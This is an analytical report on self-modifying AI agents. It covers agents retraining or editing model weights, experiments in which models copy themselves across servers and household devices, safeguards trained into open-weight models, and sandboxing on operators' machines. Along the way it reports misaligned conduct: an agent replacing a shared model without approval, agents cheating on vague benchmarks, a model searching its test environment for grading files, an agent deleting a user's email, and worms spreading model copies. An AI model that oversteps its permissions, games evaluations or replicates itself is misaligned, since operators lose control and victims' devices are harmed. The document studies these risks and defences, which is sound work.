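Kelp is probably an easy case, though, because a program can check whether a query is correct. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes PostTrainBench, a test in which agents have ten hours and one data-centre processor to train a model for a particular benchmark. It reports that agents do well when they have a clear goal that a computer can check, and tend to fall short or cheat when the goal is vague. An agent would probably have more trouble making its model more tactful than teaching it kelp.

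### The agent had every tool it used

One could reply that the agent did its job with the tools Irregular had given it. Fine-tuning is a common way to teach a model a language it doesn't know. *Technical Report* (Hogan, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for Q, a real programming language that is rare online. A human engineer with the same access might have made the same choice.

This is a good objection to any claim that the agent was trying to escape control or wanted to alter itself. The experiment doesn't show either. The objection is a weaker reason to be unconcerned about the result, because permission to use a tool doesn't cover everything someone could do with it. An engineer who can log in to a company's servers is still expected to ask before replacing a model that several services depend on.

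People also give agents access without meaning to. According to *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), a bug in one of Irregular's own test environments gave Google's Gemini internet access in May 2026, and the model got into the systems of three real companies.

An agent that runs under its owner's account on a personal computer can usually do whatever the owner can, including overwriting the model's file and installing training software, even if the owner never decided to allow this. Irregular's set-up is therefore fairly close to the default at home, though it may look artificially permissive for a company.

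### What else changed in the model

Irregular demonstrated two side effects of retraining. The new model could memorise private details during training and repeat them later, even if it could no longer read the files they came from. Retraining also removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every application and agent that used the shared model. (Some developers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining.)

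The first of these makes ordinary file permissions less useful. Suppose an agent at a small clinic fine-tunes a model on real messages from patients. The clinic's appointment chatbot has no permission to open those messages, but it now runs on the fine-tuned model, which may be able to repeat them. Deleting the messages wouldn't remove that ability.

These demonstrations show what can happen, but don't establish that a repair like the kelp one usually has such effects. Still, someone who tested only the kelp queries would find neither problem. Lost refusals are easier to look for than leaked information, because the tester can repeat requests that the old model refused. If the model reveals a patient's name in response to one prompt in 1,000, a tester who tries 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the leak (0.999¹⁰⁰). Checking the training data beforehand is likely to be easier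 than finding out afterwards what the model has memorized.

### Systems that retrain models by design

Other researchers have built systems designed to change a model's weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 entries from work on automated agents and found that five changed weights, while most of the rest changed only code and prompts. The paper's own system was the only one that fully did both.

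In SIA, an agent built on gpt-oss-120b attempts a task, and a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full record of the attempt. The second agent then either rewrites the first agent's scaffold or retrains its model, using a training method that the second agent chooses. On every task, it started with the scaffold and retrained the model when progress stalled.

One task was to read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and choose the right charge from 191 possibilities. The first version was right 13.5% of the time. Changes to the scaffold raised this to 50.0%, and retraining raised it to 70.1%. The best earlier system had reached 45.0%.

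The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes the successful ones more likely. SIA used a version that limits each update. It maximises this quantity:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is an output's probability divided by its probability before the update, A is how much better than expected the output was, and "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With a typical ε of 0.2, raising a good output's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. This prevents sudden changes, but ten updates at the limit would still make an output about six times as likely (1.2¹⁰).

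The final score of 70.1% may be too high, because it seems to come from the same cases that guided the training. Each attempt was a program for sorting cases, and Hebbar and colleagues describe running these programs on the test cases to calculate the reward. It is also hard to tell whether the model learned about criminal law or just got better at writing programs that sort text.

Retraining also helped on the other two tasks, which were speeding up a program for graphics processors and cleaning up noisy biological data. *SIA-W* reports similar results for a closely related system, where retraining added 16 percentage points on the legal task and improved results on each of the other two by 19%.

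SIA is in some ways easier to oversee than Irregular's agent. Its designers chose to allow retraining, a fixed program graded the results, and the agent doing the task could read the test data but not change it. SIA also depended on two outside companies, while Irregular's agent needed none. Anthropic hosted the model that ordered the retraining, and a cloud company called Modal supplied the processors, so either could have cut off its service. But SIA's grader checked only performance on the task, so its scores would not show whether a model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse.

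### Approving training and deployment separately

Irregular argues that training and deployment can each be legitimate, but that together they produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model, and on how the new model is tested and approved before use.

Permission to train and permission to deploy carry different risks. An agent that can train but not deploy produces a file that no application uses until someone approves it, though the file may already contain private information. An agent that can deploy but not train could still download another model, perhaps one whose safeguards somebody has removed, and put it into service. Control over deployment is therefore more important than control over training for preventing changes in behaviour, but less important for protecting privacy.

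Some engineers already work with this kind of separation. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, that edits the weights of a large recommendation system. It tries each edit on one day's data, retests those with larger effects on other days, and discards any whose effects reverse. The agent tested more than 2,000 combinations of edits. Engineers chose which of the successful candidates to try on real users, and the agent could deploy a model only after an engineer approved it. So human approval doesn't have to mean reviewing every experiment. But these engineers had an advantage over most operators because they could measure what they wanted from the system.

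The agent in *Weight Coding* also changed weights directly, without a training run, and language models can now do this to other language models. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit about 0.016% of the weights of a small Qwen model, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An audit described in Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) found that changing the Qwen model's settings also recovered much of its performance, so much of the gain may have been possible without editing weights.

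*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) is closer to Irregular's case because the model edits its own weights, not another model's. The experiments also included repairing a damaged copy of the model. Blocking an agent's access to training software would not stop it from editing weights directly, so a permission to "train" needs to cover every change to the weights.

At home, the same person usually installs the agent, owns the files and approves the changes. That person could let the agent save new models under new names but decide which one to load. They could also keep the old weights, which take up only about 14 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. Restoring the old file would bring back a refusal lost in retraining, but it could not take back anything the new model had already revealed.

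The operator would do better to test the new model before the agent switches to it, using the old model or a fixed program to run the tests. If the agent runs the tests after switching, any fault in the new model may affect how the agent judges the results.

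## Models that copy themselves onto other people's devices

Irregular's agent retrained its own model on machines its operator controlled, so the operator could have reloaded the old file. A replicator is a model that copies itself to other machines and runs there without human help. The owners of those machines don't know it is there, so nobody reads its files, approves its changes or tests how it behaves. International statements on AI safety often list self-replication among the few red lines that AI systems should not cross.

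In 2026 three groups of researchers tested how close open-weight models are to copying themselves onto other people's devices. Their experiments show that the models can already spread between poorly protected computers when somebody builds a program for that purpose. The evidence that they could spread through household gadgets is much weaker.

### What a replicator has to do

An ordinary computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, can be tiny. A self-copying AI agent must also move a language model, usually several gigabytes in size, and get it running on the new machine's hardware. The copy must then be able to repeat the process. If a strong model installs a weak one that can't copy itself, the spread stops unless the strong model keeps installing copies.

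UK AISI's RepliBench splits self-replication into parts and tests models on each one. In early results, seven leading models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to get copies running on it and to keep their access. One task checks whether a copy can make another copy. UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed every part could carry out the whole process.

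### Copying between servers

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable computer and start an open-weight Qwen model there, along with a copy of the agent's own harness and prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6% to 19%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with an 81% success rate, but it was copying Qwen's weights. Opus's own weights were on Anthropic's servers, out of its reach. Anthropic could therefore have stopped Opus by suspending the account, but any copies already made would have kept running on Qwen, with Qwen's lower success rate.

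A low success rate doesn't necessarily stop a replicator, because a copy can try several machines. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is:

R = machines tried × success rate

The number of copies grows if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1. For that to happen, each copy would have to try at least four machines if 33% of attempts succeed, or at least 17 if 6% do.

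Success rates would probably be lower outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. O'Reilly still thought the research was valuable.

A larger test followed in June. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human help. On average the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm broke into 73.8%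 of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm found on average.)

The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. When it captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there. On a weaker machine it installed only the agent program, which sent its requests to the model on another captured machine. A small device could therefore help the worm spread even though it could not run the model. The owners of the captured machines paid for the computing, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing.

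Models of this size had done poorly in earlier hacking tests. They forgot passwords they had found or repeated attempts that had already failed. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough but know too little, so they built a harness that stored discoveries and supplied technical facts when the model needed them. The Mendel Gödel Machine's results on programming tasks are consistent with this argument, since a small model improved greatly when only its scaffold changed.

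The researchers had put common weaknesses on all the machines, so the 62% is not an estimate of how far the worm would get in a typical office. They also gave it no way to hide its traces, because that ability would have made the work more useful to criminals. An attacker's version might be harder to notice.

### Fifteen television boxes

Both of those studies relied on processors powerful enough to run a fairly large model. In October, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) whether a replicator could use cheap household devices instead. They ran several separate experiments, and no model spread itself from one television box to another in any of them.

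One experiment tested whether a model could set up inference (get a trained model running) on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. This is an important difference from ordinary malware, which usually works only on the kinds of device its author planned for.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another experiment, which tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

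A model divided like this is also fragile, because it needs every box to produce each token. If each of the 15 boxes had a 1% chance of being unplugged in a given hour, the chance of losing at least one would be 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The model would then stop working unless another box held a copy of the missing piece.

A single computer could hold a much smaller model, but such models are not very competent. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, installed a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

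The third experiment comes closest to replication. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself over and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%.

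GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the imitation devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model directed the worm from a separate server. Any model it installed on the devices must have been smaller, and the smaller models in the study could do individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. The devices also had an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on success in the real world, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a full rogue replicator.

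Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. He noted that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and that the programs were explicitly instructed to spread. He is right that the experiment does not show a model copying itself, but his objection is weaker against the worm from the Toronto-led study, whose copies ran the same model as the original and made further copies.

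### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate and say small replicators may be possible soon after.

That date is only weeks away, and it looks early for household devices. Even Ahmad Osman, who was optimistic, predicted that a gaming card, which has far more memory than a television box, would run a model this capable by late 2027. But Zhou and Freeman's forecast covers a single skill, and a small model could catch up in one skill long before it caught up in general.

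The forecast may already be out of date on better hardware. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model completed the whole job in a third of attempts, five months before Zhou and Freeman reported that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could not reliably do so. The two teams used different tasks and harnesses (the programs that surround the model), which probably explains most of the disagreement. Claims about what "small models" can do are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

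A model that matched GLM-5.2 would still be limited by the speed of its hardware. If it had to write 50,000 tokens to take over another group of boxes, a group of 15 television boxes would need about 36 hours to write them. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies would take days to double.

### How much a large replicator could do

Suppose a replicator controlled two million television boxes. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model:

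2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

All two million boxes together would produce only about as much text as 1,000 good laptops running gpt-oss-120b. The copies could not combine their speed on a hard problem, because a model usually has to finish one step before starting the next. They would be better suited to many small, separate jobs, such as sending fraudulent messages or looking for more devices.

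An attacker with money could get the same computing power more easily by renting it, but no company can switch off hijacked devices by closing an account.

### Ability and inclination

The experiments measured what models can do when somebody wants them to spread. People designed the worms, chose the goal and started the first copy. In Palisade's test, the agent also passed on its prompt, so each new copy received instructions that a person had written. The experiments don't show that a model would copy itself without being told to.

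The first real self-replicating model may be one that a criminal releases on purpose. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says that attackers who use AI agents to speed up existing kinds of crime are a more realistic concern than a leading model spreading across the internet on its own.

Still, a model could start to replicate without any general tendency to do so, just as Irregular's agent retrained its own model only because this helped with its task. An agent with instructions to keep a service running at all costs might decide that it needs a spare copy on another machine. Tests of ability can't show whether it would then stop at one copy.

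After release, differences between copies could matter more than the original instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. These notes are a form of self-modification, like an OpenClaw agent's memory, but with no operator who could read or delete them.

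Copies with different notes might spread at different speeds. If one version doubled every three days and another every four, the faster version would have 32 times as many copies after 60 days (2²⁰ ÷ 2¹⁵). It would take over even without a gate to select it. It might be faster because its notes were more accurate, or because they no longer included a limit that its author had set. The experiments were too short to show whether this would happen in practice.

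### What defenders can still do

Most of the available defences are the ones people already use against other malware, and sceptics see little need for anything else. Their case is good for large models and well-run company networks. A model like Anthropic's Mythos is too big to run outside a data centre, and Watkins doesn't think it feasible for such a model to copy itself. Smaller models and neglected home devices are harder to deal with.

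**Patching** has stopped earlier worms because each one could exploit only the weaknesses its author had programmed it to use. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months before. The worm from the Toronto-led study looked for a different weakness on each machine. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public after its model was trained. Owners may therefore have less time to install an update, and fixing one flaw does not prevent such a worm from using others.

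Patching doesn't have to reach every machine, however. If copies pick their targets at random, defenders can stop the growth by protecting more than this share of the machines:

share to protect = 1 − 1/R

If each copy would otherwise make two more, protecting just over half of the machines is enough to stop the spread. If each would make five, defenders have to protect more than 80%. Off-brand television boxes may be the hardest to protect, since their makers often provide no updates.

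Separating devices from each other also reduces R, by limiting how many machines a copy can try to infect. A household can put its television box on a guest network so that the box can't reach the family laptop. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation and of "zero-trust" systems, in which a machine has to prove its identity even to others on the same network. Isolation could be particularly effective against a worm like theirs, because its copies on weak devices need to reach a graphics processor that the worm has captured.

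Watkins also argues that defenders would notice hundreds of gigabytes moving across a monitored network, but smaller models are much smaller files. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would take about 41 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, while a 27-billion-parameter model would take 90 minutes. Few households monitor their networks. An internet provider might notice that a customer's television box had begun sending gigabytes of data, but it would not see a copy passing between two devices in the same home.

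Download sites could help limit replication. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator could download its weights from a public site on each new machine instead of copying them from the previous one. If thousands of television boxes requested the same language model, the site's operators would have good reason to block them and warn the internet providers. But this would slow down only a replicator that used the site, and strict download limits would also affect the many servers that fetch a model every time they start.

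Seizing a server works best against a worm when every copy depends on that server. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it attacked a machine. Police could have disabled a worm like the one in Anthropic's test by seizing the server from which GLM-5.2 directed it. The worm in the Toronto-led study had no central server, since every captured graphics processor could run the model. Defenders could still look for those processors first, because the copies on weaker devices depend on them.

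Without a central point to seize, defenders would have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared. If the number of copies doubles every d days, they have to remove at least this share of them each day to stop the growth:

share to remove = 1 − 2^(−1/d)

| Doubling time | Time from one copy to 133,000 | Share to remove each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 51 days | 21% |
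| 7 days | 119 days | 9% |

A slow replicator is much easier to control, which is one reason the low speed of television boxes matters. Early detection helps even more. If the number of copies doubles every three days, there would be about 1,000 after a month, and removing a fifth of those in a day would mean cleaning some 3,000 boxes. Three weeks later, it would mean cleaning more than 400,000.

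Someone would also have to clean the infected devices. An owner can usually remove the replicator with a factory reset, but only after learning that something is wrong, and the same weakness may let it back in. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair vulnerable machines. This could work well on a company's own network. Releasing such a program on the internet would mean breaking into strangers' devices, and the program could cause damage of its own. In 2003 a worm called Welchia removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks those computers were on.

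## Safeguards built into open weights before release

Once a model is running on an operator's laptop or a stranger's television box, its developer can no longer change it. The developer therefore has to build in any safeguards before publishing the weights, by choosing what to train into the model and what to leave out.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, train it to resist later retraining, or remove dangerous material from the text it learns from. An operator can't apply this last method to a finished model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, filtering the training text requires large amounts of computing power and data, and access to the original training process.

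### Training a model to refuse

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a recent example of refusal training. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 250 GB, so Beam needs a server.

Reflection first gave a model its written safety policy and a request, and had it draft several answers with its reasoning. A second model threw out drafts that helped with something harmful or refused something harmless. A third rewrote the reasoning so it no longer recited the policy. The model in training then learned from these examples without seeing the policy, so it had to work from the principles.

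The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or redirecting them towards something safe. In tasks that involved tools, the judge's input also identified the unsafe action.

Reflection's finished model refused 88.9% of harmful test requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The two goals conflict. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but its score on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. When Reflection merged this model with another it had trained for coding and similar work, the score on harmful requests fell by 4.4% and the score on harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

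Anyone with a model's weights can remove its learned refusals. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, therefore says that refusals are not a durable safeguard. Refusal training mostly changes what a model will do with its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have tried for years to make safeguards harder to undo. Some simulated an attacker's retraining while they trained the model, and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack achieved less. Others used circuit breaking, which pushes the model's internal activity in an unrelated direction on text about a dangerous subject, so that the model can't process it coherently. The training also includes harmless text, on which it keeps the model's internal activity unchanged.

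The inventors of these methods often reported that the safeguards withstood retraining on thousands of examples. Independent testers judged them less favorably. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still puts the limit at several hundred steps.

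Results are also hard to compare because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), each study chooses its own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. To study this safely, they chose biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

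Their filter had two stages. The first was a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that estimated from the whole text whether the document was really about the unwanted subject. For example, a farming newsletter that mentioned pathogens twice would go to the classifier, which would probably keep it. The classifier used about 0.8% as much computing power as training the language model.

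The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged.

The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects or common-sense reasoning.

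Researchers filtered some biology out of models' training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted the retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think that good training data would be the bigger obstacle, because the biology documents and the tests that went with them were part of a project that cost over $200,000. Casper and colleagues are less sure that a shortage of data would stop anyone. (O'Brien and Casper were lead authors of both papers.)

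Another of their tests may matter more for self-modifying agents. They retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an operator or agent might do for an innocent purpose. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the retraining did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject. Filtering would therefore probably still work after a repair like the one in Irregular's experiment, where retraining removed a refusal.

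The researchers also tried teaching models false facts about the subject. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with biology.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters and fit on an ordinary laptop, so the results apply to roughly the size of model that people run at home. But these models were weaker than others of that size, and the researchers had not trained them to hold conversations or act as agents.

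In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) provide some evidence on how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Removing every page that contained such a phrase would also throw away a lot of useful English.

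One study used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When only the medical parts of documents were filtered out, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

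Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering makes a model worse at recognising what it should refuse. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a developer may be able to combine filtering with refusal training.

The trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Casper and colleagues report that an attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, though they suspect that the details of the method matter. Thinking Machines suggests that a capable model might work out the missing facts through general reasoning.

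### What the newest releases do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that major developers have begun using such techniques in their releases, but their effectiveness against real attackers is uncertain. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post about the study, says that companies reporting safety filtering did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or what difference it made.

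Reflection is more open about the safeguards it left out. It removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data but postponed filters for specific dangers until future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. That lead means little, since GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% and all 13 models beat the 31% mark for a typical expert.

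Given these scores, Reflection could not have kept this knowledge from people by filtering Beam alone, because they could have downloaded GLM-5.2 instead. Reflection and Thinking Machines both judged their releases partly by whether they added to the risk from existing open-weight models. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, none has much incentive to filter first.

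### Supplying what a model doesn't know

A model can use facts it never learned if somebody puts them in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the relevant summary. Models with circuit breaking still failed, because that method impairs a model's ability to use information about the subject as well as to recall it. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and also put the text in its prompt.

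A person who can find a single page that answers their question doesn't need the model, but this reply is weaker when the work involves finding and combining many sources. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than beginners, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

A self-modifying agent makes the problem worse because it can keep what it finds. It might look up a procedure once, save it as a skill and use it from then on, without any change to its weights. The harness in Guan and colleagues' worm similarly made up for knowledge its model lacked.

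### Which safeguards affect self-modification

Filtering training data removes knowledge of a subject but doesn't make an agent restrained, honest or willing to stop. The agent MJ Rathbun didn't need specialist knowledge to research Scott Shambaugh and write an insulting blog post about him, and Summer Yue's agent didn't need any to delete her email.

Developers can filter detailed scientific knowledge out of training data because it comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can't as easily prevent rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't depend on particular facts. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training.

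A developer could try to filter out knowledge that an agent needs to modify itself, such as how to fine-tune a model. But that knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which is what many people want an agent for. Editing SOUL.md requires even less knowledge, since any agent that can write to a file can do it.

Making a model resist retraining wouldn't prevent self-modification either. The methods above protect particular safeguards but let the model learn other things, so Irregular's agent could still have taught such a model kelp. Making the weights unable to learn anything new would prevent this, but Amazon (2026) promotes its open-weight model Ergo partly by saying that customers want to customise models with their own data.

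| Safeguard | What it can limit | Effect of ordinary retraining | Effect of new documents or memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Willingness to help or act | May weaken it by accident | May weaken it |
| Data filtering | Knowledge of a subject | None found | Can supply the missing facts |
| Circuit breaking | Knowledge and use of a subject | Quickly undid it | Resisted them, unless someone had also retrained the model |

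Refusal training is the only one of the three that could directly affect whether an agent changes itself. Reflection's tasks already included dangerous uses of tools. A developer could add tasks in which the dangerous action is deleting a limit from an instruction file or putting a new model into service without asking. This could help prevent accidents, because the original model is still running the agent when it considers its first change. An agent trained to ask first might have checked with Irregular before it replaced the shared model.

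Such training would be difficult to get right. Since OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites edits, the model would have to distinguish harmless changes, such as a friendlier greeting, from the removal of a safety rule. If it became too cautious, it would keep interrupting its operator about trivial edits. It might also ask less often as the agent built up memories, since even memories of harmless tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. And an operator who wanted an unrestricted agent could train the model to stop asking.

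A high refusal rate is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. During a DNA-design test, Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but an agent with the same tendency might look for the gate that controls whether its changes are kept.

The other two safeguards mainly limit how much harm an altered agent could do. An agent whose edits to itself had gradually made it willing to help with anything would be less dangerous if it knew nothing about pathogens, but that would do little to protect a user's inbox or bank account.

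### Testing altered versions before release

People will modify an open-weight model after its release, so its developer can learn more about its risks by modifying it first. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models.

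Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested what they could do. Their capabilities remained comparable to those of existing open-weight models. This test measures what Inkling can do without its refusals, but a determined attacker might also teach it new skills, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss.

Neither test covers everything that people do to open models. Casper and colleagues list several other changes that can weaken safeguards, including merging two models and quantisation. Quantisation matters especially for home users, who mostly run quantised models, so the full-precision version that a developer tests may not be the one that runs their agents.

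Tests like these also look for dangerous abilities, so they could easily miss drift. A developer could put the model in a common agent program, let it build up memories and edit its instructions for a few weeks, and then repeat the safety tests. That would cover only a few of the possible agent programs, but it would be closer to how people use these models.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes expanding access to a model in stages before releasing its weights. The company could first let a small group use the model on its servers, then open it to the public, and monitor both stages. It could also let customers fine-tune the model without downloading it. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so, and until then it could still withdraw access.

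The fine-tuning stage could be especially informative about self-modification, because Thinking Machines would see what agents and their operators were trying to teach the model. The company has a commercial interest here, since it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. It also has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

Casper and colleagues discuss a halfway option in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the company's servers. An agent built on such a model couldn't run without the company. But the two parts have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing part.

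The most obvious drawback of releasing in stages is delay. Three months of staged access would have left Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months behind the best closed models at release, instead of about two, while competitors could have released their own models immediately.

Filtering has drawbacks too, although the filter takes little compute to run. A developer may discover a mistake only after training has finished, and correcting it could mean training the model again from scratch. Filters can also remove useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered model gave correct answers to everyday health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. They had removed medical content on purpose, but a careless filter for dangerous biology could do some of the same damage. Those harmed would include people who run a model at home to keep their medical letters private.

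## Permissions, sandboxes and logs on the operator's machine

Safeguards trained into a model do little to protect a user's inbox, but the operator can limit the agent with software on their own computer. This software can control which files the agent changes and which websites it reaches, regardless of the model's output. It needs no help from an AI company, so it works even when the model runs on the same computer as the agent.

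Such limits also reduce the damage an attacker can do. MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, points out that anyone who takes control of a local agent gains the same access as the agent.

One well-documented example is OpenShell, a free, open-source program that the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in 2026. It can run OpenClaw, Claude Code and other agents without changes to their code. NVIDIA also offers NemoClaw, a package for running OpenClaw inside OpenShell. No independent test of either seems to have been published, so the description below covers how NVIDIA designed them to work, and they may perform differently in practice.

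### Limits outside the agent

Many agents' safety rules run inside the agent itself. NVIDIA argues that an agent that can rewrite its own tools shouldn't also enforce its own limits, so OpenShell enforces them from a separate program. A limit enforced this way would have stayed in place when OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes three main parts of OpenShell. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks every network request against a written policy. A gateway, also outside, stores the policy and manages the sandboxes. The agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed that the sandbox is secure. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent. If the connection doesn't recover in time, OpenShell shuts the agent down.

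### A separate account and a closed environment

An operating system decides whether a program may open a file based partly on the user account it runs under. OpenShell gives the agent a separate account without administrator rights, so it doesn't have the same access as its owner. Windows has a similar feature, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), but it is off until the user turns it on.

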